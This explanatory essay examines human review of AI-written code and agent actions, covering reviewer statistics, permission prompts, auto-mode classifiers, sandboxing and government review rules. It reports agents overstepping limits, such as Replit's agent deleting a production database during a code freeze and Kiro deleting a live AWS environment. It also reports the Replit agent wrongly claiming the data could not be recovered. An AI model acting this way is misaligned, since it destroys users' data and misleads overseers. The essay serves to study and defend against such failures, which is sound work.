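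A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from no one, one person or two people. Changes to some parts of the code, including billing, the automatic updater and the pipeline settings, always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. If the online shop had a similar list that included the checkout, a person would read the discount-code change however harmless it looked.

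After the merge, the team keeps the new code behind a flag, a switch that can turn a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use the feature first, and then the team gradually releases it to customers. If something breaks, the team can turn off the flag, release a fix or revert the change. This limits the damage from a fault that every reviewer missed, provided someone notices the fault and the damage is reversible.

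From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, the team would have merged 2,000 in September and reverted 60, or 3%. The average change would be safer, but the team would have 20% more reverts. The revert rate would have to halve for the number of reverts to stay the same. Because both published figures are minimums, the actual number of reverts could have gone up or down.

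The revert count also includes only faults that someone noticed and fixed by reverting. Turning off a flag or releasing a fix repairs the product without adding to the count, so a team that gets better at those methods will have fewer reverts even if its code is no better. Faults in September's merges had only a few weeks to surface before the article appeared in mid-October. The team also tracks incidents, and it treats a rise in either incidents or reverts as a sign that it has cut human review too far.

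Anthropic has turned parts of this process into products. Its *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file in which a customer sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve them. The company's training material *ai in the pr review loop* is more cautious, advising customers to give every part of the code a human owner who must approve changes to it, with the AI's findings as an aid.

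### How AI reviewers' suggestions compare with people's

Code authors act on suggestions from human reviewers far more often than on suggestions from AI reviewers. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each attached to a block of code. They checked whether code authors adopted suggestions that included replacement code. The last two rows of the table are calculations from the paper's numbers.

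| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations started | 123,393 | 155,397 |
| Suggestions with replacement code | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Suggestions adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Suggestions not adopted | about 11,200 | about 73,400 |

Authors adopted about as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from people, but AI reviewers made more than six times as many suggestions that authors did not adopt. Among suggestions about defects, authors adopted about 5,500 from AI reviewers and about 330 from people. That gap exaggerates the difference in detection, because only comments with replacement code count here, and a person who finds a defect often describes it and leaves the author to write the fix.

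Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit made the code more similar to the suggestion than to the original and the result stayed in the merged code. A suggestion that points out a real fault may therefore count as unadopted if the developer fixes the fault in another way. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions and found that 24.0% fit this description, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code, and 16.4% were unnecessary. Their sample came from conversations in which someone had replied. At least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers start end after the first comment, and developers may have different reasons for ignoring those suggestions.

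A reviewer's authority also affects whether authors adopt its suggestions. A human reviewer can withhold approval, so an author may accept a suggestion that is a matter of taste to get the change merged. Authors can often ignore an AI reviewer without consequence. They can adopt bad advice from either kind of reviewer.

Anthropic reports a much better record for its own tool. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. Some of the difference may be real, since the tool filters its findings before posting them and the data from Zhong and colleagues end in November 2025. But the 1% leaves out wrong findings that engineers ignored instead of marking.

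False alarms matter more when an AI reviewer can block a merge. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A model at the upper end would block most of a team's correct changes, and developers would learn to override it. Asking for more thorough reasoning may not help, because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more.

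Zhong and colleagues counted 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-written code, but the count includes the agent's replies, so some of the extra rounds are conversation with the agent. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change to a separate pull request. The agent replied that it would, but later wrote that it could not create pull requests.

### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

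Zhong and colleagues found that in 94% of the conversations in which an AI reviewer examined an agent's code, the reviewer was the same agent that had written it. A second review adds little if the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the author. Suppose an author leaves a fault in 10% of changes, and a reviewer misses 20% of faults. If the two fail independently, 2% of changes will contain a fault that gets past both. If the reviewer misses every fault the author missed, the figure is 10%, the same as with no review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family are closer to the second case, because they learned from the same data.

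Reviewing code in a fresh conversation is an easy way to remove one cause of the errors that AI authors and reviewers share. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches, sometimes in the conversation in which they had written the patch and sometimes in a fresh one. In a fresh conversation, models rated a good patch above a bad one 99% of the time. In the original conversation, this fell to between 89% and 92%, mainly because models overrated their own wrong patches. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch did not have this effect. These results support the Claude Code team's use of a fresh context, though it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

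Experiments that vary the reviewer's model give less clear-cut results. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write programs for 116 contest problems, then had each model review both sets. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Programs that worked, before and after |
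|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4%, 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4%, 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6%, 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6%, 89.7% |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own failures, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second reading. A different model was no better than Claude at fixing Claude's failures, and it broke far more working programs. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the author. However, Claude had only ten failures to fix, and contest problems state their requirements much more completely than a marketing department's request does.

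*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Two reviews by the same model overlapped more than reviews by different models, which is consistent with shared blind spots. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show whether Claude misses its own mistakes.

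In daily work, paddo has other companies' models review code after Claude has reviewed it. In 29 of 51 cases, the second model found a serious bug that Claude's review had not caught or that may have entered the code between the two reviews. One bug let a user read another user's files. However, 12 of the 29 cases came from a single pull request, and paddo also didn't compare the results with a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs.

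Using a different company's model does not make errors independent either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) collected 48 versions of one program, written in three programming languages by agents running models from several companies, and ran each version on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on general question sets, where more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers. As models improve, shared errors may therefore make up a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

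Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Human programmers showed the same tendency in the 1986 experiment that this study repeats, so their errors are not fully independent either. Diversity still helped, as the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 when three versions voted on each answer.

In the discount-code example, a second model that saw only the vague request and the diff would probably make the same assumption as the first, even if a different company built it. A reviewer with access to the whole repository could find the older function `is_still_valid` and notice the conflict, even if it were the same model that wrote the code. Giving the reviewer information that the author did not use is likely to help more than using a different model.

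### Should a person read every change?

The best argument for reading every change is that nobody knows in advance which changes are dangerous. A risk score is based on past incidents, so it may rate a new kind of fault as safe. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have broken the service's login system. Its AI reviewer caught the fault, but the example shows that a change's appearance can be a poor guide to its risk. An error in the system that sorts changes by risk also affects every change that passes through it, whereas careless reviewers affect only the changes they read. If every change must be read, authors and agents have no reason to split or describe their work so that it scores as low-risk.

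People also learn about a codebase by reading changes to it. InfoQ reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That may be fine until the agents can't resolve an incident and someone has to understand unfamiliar code quickly. Adams and colleagues think the time RADAR saves is currently worth the loss of shared knowledge, because the changes it reviews differ from those people normally review, but they warn that this balance may shift as RADAR covers more changes.

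Requiring people to read every change does not give them time to do it. Suppose a team has four times as much code as it can read carefully. Assume that careful reading catches 60% of the changes that would cause an incident, and that skimming everything at four times the speed catches 15%. The team could instead carefully read only the riskiest quarter of changes, chosen with a risk score as good as the one in Meta's illustration, where the riskiest tenth contains 60% of the incidents. If the remaining incidents are evenly spread, the next 15% of changes contain about 7%, so the team catches 60% of 67%, or 40%.

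With these assumptions, even a useless score would do no harm, because a random quarter of the changes would contain a quarter of the incidents and the team would catch 15% of them all, the same as by skimming. The result depends on how much skimming misses, which nobody has measured for AI-written changes. Risky changes are probably longer than average, so the team might not have time to review a quarter of all changes. If it reviewed only the riskiest tenth, it would still catch 36% of the incidents.

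Even after human review, changes outside RADAR at Meta cause about fifty times as many incidents per change as those RADAR merges. These figures can't be used to compare human and AI review, but an extra hour of human attention could probably prevent more harm among the changes outside RADAR than among those it merges.

Having people read only the riskier changes is easier to justify where reviewers already skim, as long as the organisation hasn't promised that a person will read everything. A team that can comfortably read all its changes gains little by reading fewer. In either case, a person needs to read some code whatever its risk score, such as code that handles payments or deletes data, because a rollback may not undo the harm.

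A team that merges changes unread can also check its sorting by having people carefully read a random sample of those changes. If they read 300 and find no serious faults, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain a fault that such a reading would reveal. That may not be reassuring for teams that merge the most changes. Anthropic's main codebase took in more than 30,000 changes a day in September 2026, and 1% of those would be more than 300 faulty changes a day.

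## Agent actions that a code review never sees

A team that reads every merged change still sees only what changed in the code. An agent fixing discount codes may also query the customer database, install a package, restart a test server and delete some old records. If its pull request adds two lines, the reviewer sees only those lines.

Code review has always missed actions that don't change the code. A human developer with access to the live database can empty a table without leaving a trace in any diff, and teams have long relied on permissions, backups and the developer's caution to guard against this. A coding agent works faster and runs more commands, and it may run a command that nobody has considered. An artefact review happens too late to stop a harmful command, so prevention requires an action approval or a limit on what the agent can reach.

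Some harmful agent actions don't appear in a diff. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from Anthropic's internal log. Agents deleted branches from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user intended.

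### Which actions appear in a diff

| Action | Visible in the diff? | Can someone undo it? | Control that acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in the project | Yes | Yes, from the repository's history | Code review before the merge |
| Installing a package | Only if the project's list of libraries changes | Partly; code in the package may already have run | A list of approved packages; an isolated environment |
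| Reading customer records or a password | No | No, though the team can replace the password | Credentials without access to them |
| Sending data to an outside address | No | No | A block on outgoing connections |
| Changing who may access a system | Only if the team keeps permissions in the repository | Yes, but not what someone did with the access meanwhile | A separate right to change permissions |
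| Deleting records by direct command | No | Only from a backup | Read-only access, or a separate test database |
| Rebuilding a live server | Only if its configuration is in the repository | The server, yes; the outage, no | A separate right to deploy; a previewed plan |
| Deleting records through a script in the change | Yes | Only from a backup | Code review, with a trial run on a copy of the data |

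A session log can show the reviewer some of the actions that don't appear in the code. If the agent's tool attaches a list of commands to the pull request, the reviewer can see, for example, that the agent read the customer table. But the reviewer sees the list only after the commands have run, which is too late to prevent an irreversible action, and a long session may contain hundreds of commands.

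### Two incidents without a faulty merge

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses, with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and had warned the agent not to change anything, eleven times in capital letters. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. He restored it manually, Fortune (2025) reported.

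The agent also generated an apology stating that it had "panicked", which the press repeated widely. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of why it ran a command. A plainer explanation for the extent of the damage is that Replit's apps used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr concedes that it had never occurred to its team that the two shared a database.

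Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and production databases, better recovery and a planning-only mode. In a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said separating the databases was meant to prevent such a deletion "categorically". Replit's documentation now describes agent sessions that work on the development database and can only read from a copy of the production data.

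A pull-request review could not have prevented the deletion, because the agent ran the command directly against the live data without needing a merge. A reviewer might have asked which database the agent was using, but even a careful reading of the app's code might not have prompted that question, because the shared database came from Replit's platform.

The second incident happened at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Citing the same report, The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and that nobody else had to approve the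 change, although AWS normally requires a second person's approval.

In a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon rejects the newspaper's conclusion and blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one region, and that it received no customer inquiries. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Amazon also told reporters that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

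The two accounts differ mainly over what to blame. Neither attributes the outage to faulty merged code, so on either account a pull-request review would have had nothing to examine. A second person asked to approve deleting a live environment might well have refused. Amazon's statements do not make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked or had configured Kiro not to ask. Amazon is probably right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but this is a reason to restrict permissions for both agents and people. Its remedies included "mandatory peer review for production access", which brings in a second person before the action.

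Amazon later drew a similar distinction about outages in its retail business. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that only one of the incidents discussed at an internal meeting in March 2026 involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Fortune, citing CNBC, also reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Whichever version is right, a company that counts only faults in AI-written code will miss harm that an agent causes through its actions.

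### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A permission prompt is the simplest form of action approval. The agent proposes a command, the tool pauses and displays it, and the user allows it, refuses it, or turns off the prompt for similar commands.

Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. If one prompt in 1,000 proposed something dangerous, a user who judged every prompt correctly and only on safety would approve 99.9% of them, so users could have a high approval rate whether or not they paid attention. Users also reject 39% of plans, but this doesn't show whether they check prompts for safety, because they may reject a plan when they prefer a different design. To find out whether prompts protect anyone, researchers have to look at what users do when a dangerous command appears.

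Anthropic published such a test in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, the AI model that can decide in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

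| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Both approved about one in ten dangerous commands.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Developers call this decline approval fatigue. It explains only a small part of the failure, though, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Showing people fewer prompts would therefore not be enough, at least for people like these testers.

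It is less clear how far the result applies to developers at work. Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the study in the article announcing that the product would become the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no data of their own to lose. A developer at the shop would recognise the name of the live orders database and might stop at a command to delete it, but a hired tester has no reason to care which database is deleted. The testers were also not told to watch for danger. In a study by Braz and colleagues, such an instruction greatly improved detection among code reviewers.

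Even if developers on their own projects blocked four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop only 54% of them, well short of the classifier's 89%. The study is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence of the exact share of dangerous commands that developers would block.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

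These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag both modes equally often. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of them would be 63 harmful sessions. If they flagged 3,000 auto-mode sessions, 2.4% would be 72, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Users also choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, much as Meta's RADAR sends riskier changes to people.

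Many users no longer see most permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of those users had a rule that allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. An organisation whose policy relies on developers approving each command should therefore check their settings.

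Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even though it reported that people catch one dangerous command in seven. The advice makes sense if people judge better when approval requests are rare and concern something they can recognise as important. The 39% rejection rate for plans is consistent with that explanation, but the tester study did not examine it.

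### Handing the decision to a classifier

Auto mode divides actions by how much harm they could do. The agent can read files, search the code and edit files inside the project without asking. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder go to the classifier. Anthropic allows the project edits because developers can review them through version control. Auto mode therefore relies on artefact review for those edits, and a team that merges them unread removes that check.

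The classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot sway it. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about the action and can allow it. After a refusal, the agent looks for another approach. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

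Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions but let through 17% of the overeager ones. With so few overeager cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

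Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates when the request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier stress test by Ji and colleagues, in which auto mode approved most actions beyond the authorised scope. The 2026 study itself covers Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposes deleting a colleague's, and the permission checker approves.

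Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Out-of-scope actions approved: scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: scope stated |
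|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents had the sentence from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. The checkers' answers also varied between passes. Given the same 24 actions under the original requests, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 in three passes.

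These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's tester study, because that study used commands that look dangerous to anyone, while most of these were ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. A checker cannot apply a restriction that nobody has stated. A human approver might happen to know it, just as a colleague at the shop might know about the marketing form. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they always included the restriction that mattered. A user who forgot to mention colleagues' files in the request could also forget them in the scope statement.

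Reading a command may also not be enough, because the same command can have different effects depending on where it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever cleaning steps a project defines, so it can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records which files it changed and which connections it attempted, and has a model judge that record. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state.

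They tested this on tasks in which the harm came from a tool that the command called. With their system, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under the six existing systems they tried. Their system blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy, because no system can take back an email or a payment. The researchers therefore cut off the network while the commands ran.

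### Limits that hold when nobody is watching

A prompt or a classifier works only if it leads to the right decision each time. Other controls, such as Replit's separate databases, make a harmful action impossible or its damage recoverable regardless of what anyone decides. Amazon's peer review still depends on the second person's judgement, so it isn't this kind of control.

The most direct safeguard is to give the agent credentials that cover only its task. To fix the discount codes, it needs to edit the checkout's code and use a test database. If its database account cannot write to production, a mistaken deletion there fails with an error message. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes a case in which an agent had broader access. In April 2026, an agent working for the startup PocketOS ran into an error in a test environment, and the access token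 available to it also worked on production. The agent deleted the live data with one request to the hosting company, Railway, which did not ask for confirmation.

Isolated environments serve the same purpose by giving the agent a copy to work on, but they protect the live files only if the copy doesn't link to them. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) reports that in September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to work in a test copy and leave the original files alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were only links to the live files. When the agent cleared the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. Ten similar tasks had gone well before, so the developer had no obvious reason to be on guard.

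Keeping deployment rights separate prevents the agent from releasing its own work. The agent's account can open a pull request, but only the deployment system can change production, and only after the required approvals. Code review depends on this separation because an agent that can log in to the live server and edit the program there can bypass branch protection.

A team can require a previewed plan for changes to servers and networks. Tools such as Terraform compare the configuration a team wants with what is running, then list what they would create, alter and destroy. Changing a database's name in a configuration file may be a one-word edit in the diff, while the plan shows that the tool will destroy the database and create an empty one. If Kiro's change at AWS had been previewed this way, someone could have seen the deletion of a live environment listed in the plan. A preview helps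 only if someone reads it and the tool then carries out that exact plan, rather than a new one that may differ because the live system has changed in the meantime.

Backups are the last resort, and they also need protection from the agent. PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as its live data, so a single request deleted both. The developer who lost 48,218 files also lost the Git history that could have restored them. Backups should be stored where the agent's credentials cannot reach them, and the team should have practised restoring from them. Even then, some loss is likely. If the shop backs up its orders at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes them at 5 p.m., it loses 15 hours of orders unless it also keeps a running record of transactions.

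Even a firmly worded instruction is not a control in this sense, as Lemkin's eleven warnings show. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents with a written rules file and with a gate that refuses forbidden operations. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With the gate, none did, although it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one run, it refused the same destructive operation seven times. The agents mostly stayed within the boundaries on their own, and the gate blocked the remaining attempts to cross them.

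These limits have drawbacks. An agent with read-only access can't repair a production fault, and a test database may lack the unusual records that cause real faults. Teams can ease the first problem by issuing a credential for write access that expires after an hour and requires a second person's approval. People then have to judge only an occasional request instead of dozens of prompts a day. A low-risk project may not need all of these limits.

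### Small permissions and long sessions

Even if someone reviews every change and approves every action, they judge them one at a time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) identifies a hazard in this kind of code review, which is that nobody evaluates the combined effect of the changes. The paper applies hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation to an imagined AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. Because the company is imagined, though based on public documents, the findings are hazards to look for, not observed failures.

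The shop could run into this through a series of sensible decisions. In March, a reviewer approves a change that lets the agent read the orders table so it can produce a sales report. In May, a different reviewer lets the same environment send files to an outside analytics service. In July, the team switches off the approval prompt for the reporting script after approving it 200 times without a problem. Together, these decisions allow customers' records to leave the company without anyone's approval, and no single diff shows this. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, which would at least bring the March decision back to someone's attention in July.

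Their other concern is the length of tasks. Agents can now work for hours or a whole day, which puts more actions between human checkpoints. An agent that takes an action every 20 seconds would take 1,440 in an eight-hour run, and a person who reviews only the resulting pull request makes one decision about all of them. Monitoring during the run is of limited help because it lags behind the agent. According to the public material that Carlucci and colleagues used, OpenAI's system for watching its internal agents took about 30 minutes to review a session, enough time for 90 actions at the same rate. The September deletion took under two minutes, so a monitor with that delay could have reported it but not stopped it.

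Some runs have no user present. Claude Code can run tasks on a schedule, and those that start a new session on Anthropic's cloud normally begin in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If such a run needs a person's answer, the prompt waits until someone opens the session. This is the safe default, but a team may be tempted to widen the permissions so that an overnight job finishes by morning.

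### When merged code carries out the action

In some changes, the code under review is itself an instruction to act. A migration is a script that alters a database, and the deployment system usually runs it once, when the change goes live. Suppose the agent's discount-code change includes this one:

```sql
DELETE FROM discount_codes
WHERE expires_at < now();
```

Here the reviewer can see a deletion before it happens and prevent it by objecting. If the team deploys every merge automatically, approving the pull request also approves the deletion. Artefact review then serves as action approval, under better conditions than a permission prompt offers, because the reviewer has time, a description and colleagues to ask.

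The diff still does not show how many records the script will delete, or which ones. This script would delete codes that customers can use until that evening, because of how the marketing form stores expiry dates. A trial run on a recent copy of the production data would list the codes to be deleted, and someone from marketing would quickly spot the ones expiring that day. Reverting the change afterwards would remove the script but not bring back the codes. Replit warns in its documentation that publishing an update with database changes can need careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss.

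Deployment files and pipeline settings work similarly. A deployment file may set the number of servers, the addresses they accept connections from and the permissions they run with, and the system applies it after the merge. Pipeline settings can take effect earlier. On GitHub, a person who clicks to start the pipeline checks on an agent's change allows its code to run before anyone has approved the merge. That click is an action approval, even though the person clicking is looking at a diff. A team can name an owner for migrations, deployment files and pipeline settings, as it can for tests, so that a person who understands their effects has to approve them.

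What a script does can still change between review and deployment. The script above deletes whatever codes have expired when it runs. If the reviewer checks the list on Monday and the shop deploys on Friday, the script will also delete codes that expired in between, including any that marketing meant to extend. Repeating the trial run just before deployment would catch this, and listing the specific codes to delete in the script would prevent it.

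## What rules on human review demand and what proves compliance

Organisations that rely on human review increasingly put the requirement in writing. The wording determines whether authors can review their own AI-written code, and whether an approval given without reading the code would pass an audit. The UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, last updated in March 2026, is a short public example. The first of its ten requirements for the department's engineers is that a human must review and approve AI-assisted outputs before they reach production.

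### The Home Office standard, part by part

The standard requires reviewers to be "suitably qualified and experienced people" but doesn't define the phrase. A programmer with ten years' experience would seem to qualify for the discount-code change, but might not know how the marketing form stores dates. A team could make the requirement checkable by listing who may approve changes to each part of the codebase and enforcing the list through branch protection. An AI can't be one of these reviewers, because the standard treats AI systems as tools, not team members.

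The standard doesn't clearly rule out review by the author alone. It calls for "a human" but doesn't require someone other than the author. It says approval "usually" comes through a code review and testing, and code review normally involves a second person. But its example of a suitable pull request description mentions only that the author has reviewed and amended the AI-generated parts. The standard also requires AI-assisted code to go through the same security reviews as other code, so a team whose members already review each other's work must keep doing so, but a team that doesn't could read the standard as permitting self-review.

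"Outputs" is also undefined, and could cover documentation, tests and database scripts as well as code. If an agent deletes a test database, nothing reaches production, so the first requirement doesn't apply. If an agent deletes live data directly, as Replit's did, its command is arguably an output that reached production without review, which would breach the standard. But the code review and testing that the Home Office suggests would not have caught the command. Other, more relevant requirements are that teams use approved tools, keep restricted data away from them unless they have permission, and plan how to detect and recover from failures. None of these by itself requires anyone to approve an agent's commands.

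Teams must mark AI-assisted changes, for example by putting "[AI-assisted]" in the commit message. They should also be able to show how someone reviewed, validated and approved the AI's work, which is much harder to do from GitHub's approval records alone.

Finally, teams must test every AI-assisted change as the department's existing standards require. This standard does not prohibit the agent that wrote the code from also writing the tests, so the faulty discount-code change and its passing tests might comply.

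A development version of the Home Office's compliance form, *SEGAS-00020*, turns each requirement into a question about a codebase, to be answered "Yes", "No" or "N/A". Each team fills in the form itself. One answer covers every AI-assisted change, so a team that carefully reviewed 1,990 changes and accepted ten without proper review has no accurate option.

### What other rules require

*AI Insights*, the UK government's guidance on coding assistants, advises developers to commit only code they understand and to take sole responsibility for it. It also requires at least one human peer to review each merge into the main branch. The guidance covers all of central government, so a Home Office team that follows it can't rely on self-review.

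The government press release *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* describes this guidance more strongly, saying that developers should understand AI-assisted code and take responsibility for it as if they had written every line themselves. That comparison, which is not in the current guidance, sets a demanding standard because writing a line forces a developer to choose what it does, whereas a reader can follow the same line without considering the alternatives.

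The Ministry of Justice's *Engineering AI Governance Framework* puts more weight on approving tools than on approving code changes. A central design authority must approve each new AI tool, and users must then "carefully review" its output. The framework doesn't require a second person to read AI-written code. Its "human in the loop" principle mainly calls for a named person who is accountable for an AI model's performance and decisions. The environment department, Defra, tells its developers to scrutinise AI output as they would any third party's contribution.

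The most detailed advice comes from OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. It recommends that every AI-generated change have a human owner and a developer's explicit approval, which indicates that the developer has reviewed and understood the change. An AI reviewer's approval does not replace the developer's. The cheat sheet also recommends isolated environments, permitted commands and short-lived credentials for agents working before a merge. It advises people to review any test that an agent deletes or weakens, and to look at every file in the diff, because reviewers who concentrate on the requested change often miss the agent's other edits. It doesn't state that the approver must be someone other than the author, and it is binding only if an organisation adopts it.

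Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted output before they submit it. It rejects "blindly accepting" such output but does not require a second person to review it. This is looser than the rule Newman and colleagues describe, in which Debian requires human review of all pull requests. The resolution also encourages disclosure without requiring it. Debian's developers chose it in an August vote on eight proposals, including a complete ban on AI-written contributions, and preferred it to a proposal with a firmer expectation of disclosure by 203 votes to 148.

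| Rule | Who checks the code | Labelling of AI use | Controls on an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | A qualified human, possibly the author | Required | Approved tools, data limits, other guardrails |
| *AI Insights* | The author and at least one peer | Not mentioned | Separation from production and its secrets |
| Ministry of Justice | The person using the tool | Not mentioned for code | Approved tools, data limits |
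| OWASP | A developer, possibly the author | Record of the tool and model version | Limits on commands, network access and credentials |
| Debian | The contributor | Encouraged | Prior discussion and a human overseer for bulk changes |

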